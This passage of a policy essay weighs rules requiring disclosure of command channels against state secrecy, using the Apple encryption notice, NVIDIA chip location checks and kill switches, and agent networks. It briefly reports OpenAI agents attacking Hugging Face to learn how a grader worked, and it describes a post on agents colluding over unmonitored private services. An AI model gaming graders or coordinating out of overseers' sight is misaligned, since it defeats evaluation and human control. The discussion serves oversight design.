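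Section 255(8) of the Act forbids the company to disclose "the existence or contents of the notice to any other person" without the home secretary's permission. The ban also applies to the company's employees and contractors. The government can enforce it with an injunction, and for some notices, including those relating to interception, it can do so against companies outside the UK. "Any other person" includes an auditor, a customer and a foreign regulator. A company subject to both this law and the visibility rule would therefore have to break one of them, get permission, or withdraw the product.

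The Home Office imposed an order on Apple in January 2025, according to Computer Weekly, and the Washington Post revealed it on February 7. The order concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to a user's iCloud data on the user's own devices, so that Apple can't read the data. FIPR's *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025) describes the order as covering Apple's users worldwide. Later in February, Apple withdrew the setting in the UK, where it remains unavailable to anyone who had not already turned it on.

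Apple then challenged the order in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance powers. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused to allow this in April 2025. That August, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that the UK had agreed to drop its demand. On October 1 the Financial Times reported that the UK had issued a new order in September. The tribunal later dismissed Apple's first claim because of an unexplained "change of circumstances", and Apple brought a second claim in July 2026.

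On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice. Keenan and Basri call this the first time a court or tribunal has publicly confirmed such a notice against the government's wishes. The confirmation came 21 months after the leak and depended heavily on it. According to Martin's *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (2026), the judges found that adversaries would learn nothing from the confirmation that they couldn't find elsewhere. An unleaked notice would probably have stayed secret, because the tribunal normally has to accept the home secretary's view of the danger unless that view is irrational or legally flawed, according to Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026).

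The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. It should hear that question in the first half of 2027, partly in private.

The notice concerns reading data, so it is not an example of a secret command channel. But the ban on disclosure applies to every technical capability notice, whatever it requires, and to a separate kind, the national security notice. The ban could therefore also prevent an overseer who asks about a command channel from getting an answer.

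The government has a sensible reason for its policy to "neither confirm nor deny" that a notice exists. If officials denied false reports and stayed silent about true ones, their silence would reveal which were true. A register of channels would have the same problem. If every company without a notice could declare that it had none, a blank entry would reveal that a company had one. To keep its notices secret, a government would also have to stop companies without notices from saying so.

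A government can also choose which foreigners to tell. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the three judges, quote a letter from two members of the US Congress, who wrote that the UK had let Apple brief the US attorney general, the vice president and their staff, but had barred it from discussing the matter in further detail with Congress.

### Location checks and kill switches in AI chips

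The Chinese government has worried about control channels in the US chips that its companies buy. In July 2025 the US government let NVIDIA resume selling the H20, an AI chip designed to comply with US export limits, to China. About two weeks later, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip. The regulator cited unnamed American experts as evidence that NVIDIA could track, locate and remotely disable its chips (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). It also pointed to calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips.

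In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA denies that its chips have backdoors and argues that building one would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its main precedent is the Clipper Chip of 1993, which encrypted communications but included a backdoor for the US government. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip. NVIDIA accepts optional software that the user controls, such as a feature for wiping a lost phone, but compares a hardware kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

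This is a good argument against building a kill switch, but it doesn't show that the H20 has none. NVIDIA could hardly have proved that, because inspectors can cut open only a sample of chips. But the accusation was poorly supported and came during a trade dispute.

The calls in Congress concerned the Chip Security Act, a May 2025 bill to prevent AI chip smuggling. As drafted, it would accept facility inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

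A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip to a chip 2,000 kilometres away takes at least 20 milliseconds. A smuggler can add delay, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't reduce the round trip below that minimum. The chip has to sign its replies, or a machine closer to the server could answer in its place.

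A chip that only reports its location gives an outsider very little control. If the chip also stops working whenever it fails a location check, whoever runs the server that checks it can switch it off. The chip's owner would have to examine the software and every later update to know whether the chip can be switched off this way.

NVIDIA has since moved towards location checks. Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November 2026 that the company's representatives had privately told him they could implement the bill's measures. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called those measures "potentially infeasible". On November 30, NVIDIA announced that newer cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that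 the software estimates chips' locations from server data and communication delays, and already covers more than 100,000 chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the research centre CSET that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China.

The new requirement is consistent with NVIDIA's denial, because the software is declared and is not a switch hidden in the chip. It is less consistent with the company's praise for optional, user-controlled features, since these customers will have no choice.

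The Chip Security Act was not yet law on December 4, 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The attached version would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.

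If the bill passes, the United States will require a reporting channel in chips that other countries depend on. Yet the US Department of War excluded Anthropic partly because a supplier might alter a model the department relied on. US officials also objected to the UK's demand for a way into Americans' iCloud data, although US law has required phone companies to build wiretapping access into their networks since 1994. These positions are rational because a government trusts itself with a channel more than it trusts anyone else. But if two rivals each want a channel and proof that the other has none, no chip can satisfy both.

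### Good reasons for concealment

Some channels are hidden for good reasons. A company might hide its emergency shutdown channel, for example, because an intruder who knows how the company will cut off a hijacked agent can block that route first. An agent might also block it. Many of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how a grader worked, so it seems prudent to keep agents from learning too much about the controls on them.

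Defensive monitoring is another reason to hide a channel. A company that suspects one of its administrators can't tell that person which account it will use to watch them and, if necessary, lock them out.

A complete register of command channels would also expose decoys, which are fake logins that no honest person has any reason to use. Any attempt to use one is a warning of a possible intruder. Decoys command nothing, so the visibility rule doesn't require anyone to list them, but an intruder with the register could identify them by their absence. If the intruder found 15 logins and only 12 of them were registered, they would know to avoid the other three.

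Suppliers also cite trade secrets, which are a weaker reason to hide a channel. A supplier can keep the workings of a diagnostic link secret and still disclose that the link exists, who can use it and what it can change.

The most general worry is that a full list would help attackers. An intruder in the four-server network now has to find the few weak routes among 192, and a register that named everyone with a password would spare the intruder much of that search.

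These are all reasons to hide a channel from attackers, staff or agents, but the rule requires only that the overseer can see it. These reasons count against the rule mainly if the overseer leaks information or is the person under suspicion.

The intrusions by Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government, are relevant to several of these reasons. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA announced that hackers affiliated with China had broken into several telecommunications companies, stolen customers' call records and copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. The Wall Street Journal had reported a month earlier that the hackers might have reached the systems the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps.

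A public law requires such systems, so their existence was no secret and the case doesn't test whether secrecy would have protected them. It supports NVIDIA's point that a built-in way in is useful to whoever reaches it. It also supports keeping targets secret, since a foreign agency that learns which phones the police are tapping may learn which of its spies they suspect. The case also shows that listing a channel does not make it safe, and a central register of command channels would attract the same kind of intruder. On balance, the case is a better argument for building fewer such channels than for hiding them.

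### A confidential inspector

The obvious compromise is to show the full list to an inspector who must keep it secret. The UK does something similar with its notices. A senior judge called a judicial commissioner must approve each one, and a company can ask for a review that also involves a technical advisory board. The tribunal split its September 2026 hearing in the Apple case into a public part, a part that excluded the campaign groups that had brought a parallel claim, and a part that excluded Apple as well. A lawyer appointed by the tribunal argued for the excluded parties.

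Confidential inspection should work fairly well for decoys, emergency controls and trade secrets. The inspector can check that a decoy commands nothing, and the public learns only that somebody has checked.

The inspector's copy of the register is a risk, because an inspector responsible for 1,000 companies would hold 1,000 registers that attackers could use. The inspector could instead read each register at the company and take away only a hash of it. The inspector could then detect any later change to the register, and anyone who stole the hash would learn nothing useful.

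The compromise is much weaker when the secret belongs to a state. British judges know what is in the Apple notice, but Apple needs the home secretary's permission to tell an inspector in another country. An American inspector who vouched for NVIDIA's chips would not reassure China. A joint team might, but only if both governments let it see everything, including whatever they had ordered companies to hide.

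### Networks with several owners or none

Suppose three companies, each in a different country, own four of the twelve agents each. Of the 132 directed pairs, 36 are within a company and 96 are between companies. Each company can record its own end of a message. If one country doesn't adopt the visibility rule, 64 of the 96 cross-border pairs have only one end under the rule, and the overseer learns nothing about the servers of the company in that country.

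Each of these agents has a known owner. *Infrastructure exists for secret collusion in large private agent networks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead considers agents run by many unconnected people. These agents keep memories between sessions, copy useful behaviour from one another and talk over private services. One existing service, AgentDM, is designed not to monitor what agents send. The post doesn't claim that such a network exists, and it acknowledges that nobody has shown the separate parts working together. If one did form, no single company could register its channels.

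Regulators also can't rely on the developers of open-weight models to disclose every command channel. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run agents on their own machines, where the developer can't see who instructs the agents. The developer could still declare what went into the training, but not channels that other people add later.

The post therefore proposes enforcing duties through services that agents still need, such as cloud computing, payments, identity checks and software registries. None of these providers sees the whole network, but each could require a named account holder and keep logs. This seems the most promising approach, because agents still depend heavily on people's money. The post describes one supposedly self-supporting agent that had earned about 3.5 cents and paid about $156 for computing, with a single funder covering most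 of the difference. That agent is not really ownerless, and a duty could bind the funder if payment records revealed the funder's identity.

The approach becomes weaker as agents move to privately owned computers and to services in countries that don't cooperate. Kill switches are also less useful here, because switching off one agent does not cancel the tasks it has given to other agents or delete the copies it has made of its memory.

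### When silence costs less than disclosure

A supplier that is free to disclose a channel may still prefer not to. Suppose it discovers an undeclared login in one of its products. Disclosing the login would cost it $2 million in repairs and lost sales. If it said nothing and a regulator found the login, it would lose $20 million in total.

| Chance that the regulator finds the login | Average cost of silence | Cost of disclosure |
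|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.2 million | $2 million |
| 5% | $1 million | $2 million |
| 10% | $2 million | $2 million |
| 26% | $5.2 million | $2 million |

In general, if disclosure costs *D*, being caught costs *F* and the chance of detection is *p*, silence is cheaper whenever *p* is less than *D*/*F*. Here the threshold is 10%, which is hard to reach with audits that often miss hidden channels.

A government could raise the penalty, *F*, but at a 1% chance of detection it would have to exceed $200 million, and a supplier worth $50 million can't lose more than $50 million. Lowering the cost of disclosure, *D*, may be easier. If suppliers that came forward got time to repair the fault confidentially, and disclosure then cost $500,000, the threshold chance of detection would fall to 2.5%.

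The incentive to search is even weaker. Suppose the supplier thinks there is a 20% chance that its product contains such a login, and a search would cost $300,000. With a 5% chance of detection, not searching costs 0.2 × 0.05 × $20 million = $200,000 on average, so the supplier saves money by not searching. If the law punished only those who knew about a channel and hid it, not searching would cost nothing.

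Many companies publish flaws in their own products, as NVIDIA did with the built-in credentials in its software, partly because customers need to install the fix. But a company that declares every channel risks looking worse than a rival that declares none.

### Whistleblowers, liability and contracts

Whistleblowers could raise the chance of detection at a lower cost than audits. If five employees know about the login, and each has an independent 2% chance per year of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so within three years is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%. At that probability, disclosing the login clearly costs the company less than hiding it. Protection against dismissal would presumably raise the 2%, although a company determined to hide something could tell fewer people. Whistleblowers can't report a channel that nobody in the company remembers, and they can't safely reveal a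 British notice because the ban on disclosure applies to them too.

A law could also make suppliers liable for any harm done through a channel they had not declared, even if they had not been careless. The regulator would not need to find the channel beforehand, since the harm would draw attention to it. Victims would still have to prove which route the intruder used, and the records may be gone by then, as many were in Athens. Suppliers might also protect themselves with vague declarations, such as one saying that the manufacturer may access the device for maintenance. A declaration should therefore count only if it states who can use the channel and what they can do with it.

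Buyers can require similar declarations in their contracts. Contracts can bind foreign suppliers more easily than laws can, because the supplier accepts the terms to make the sale. A government or a large bank can insist on this, but a company with four servers usually can't. A supplier under a secrecy order might also sign a false declaration. The buyer could ask it to renew the declaration every three months, so that a missed renewal would warn the buyer. A government that wanted to keep its orders secret would have good reason to forbid this arrangement.

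### Duties about harm

A different kind of duty would limit the harm that anyone can do. The company with twelve agents might have to show that no single person, supplier or agent could cause more than a stated loss by any route. Its daily limit of $20,000 would meet that duty for payments, provided nobody could bypass the program that enforces it. The company would not have to reveal its decoys, and a payment service could apply the same limit to agents with unidentified owners.

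This works best for foreseeable, measurable harms. Payments are easy to cap, but the damage from a leaked database or a misleading summary is much harder to limit. The company also has to know who can change the payment program, so it still needs a register for that program and its server.

A duty about harm doesn't avoid the conflict with state secrecy either. A law requiring Apple to ensure that only its customers could read their backups would contradict a notice requiring Apple to remain able to read them. Apple would again have to break one law or the other, or withdraw the product.
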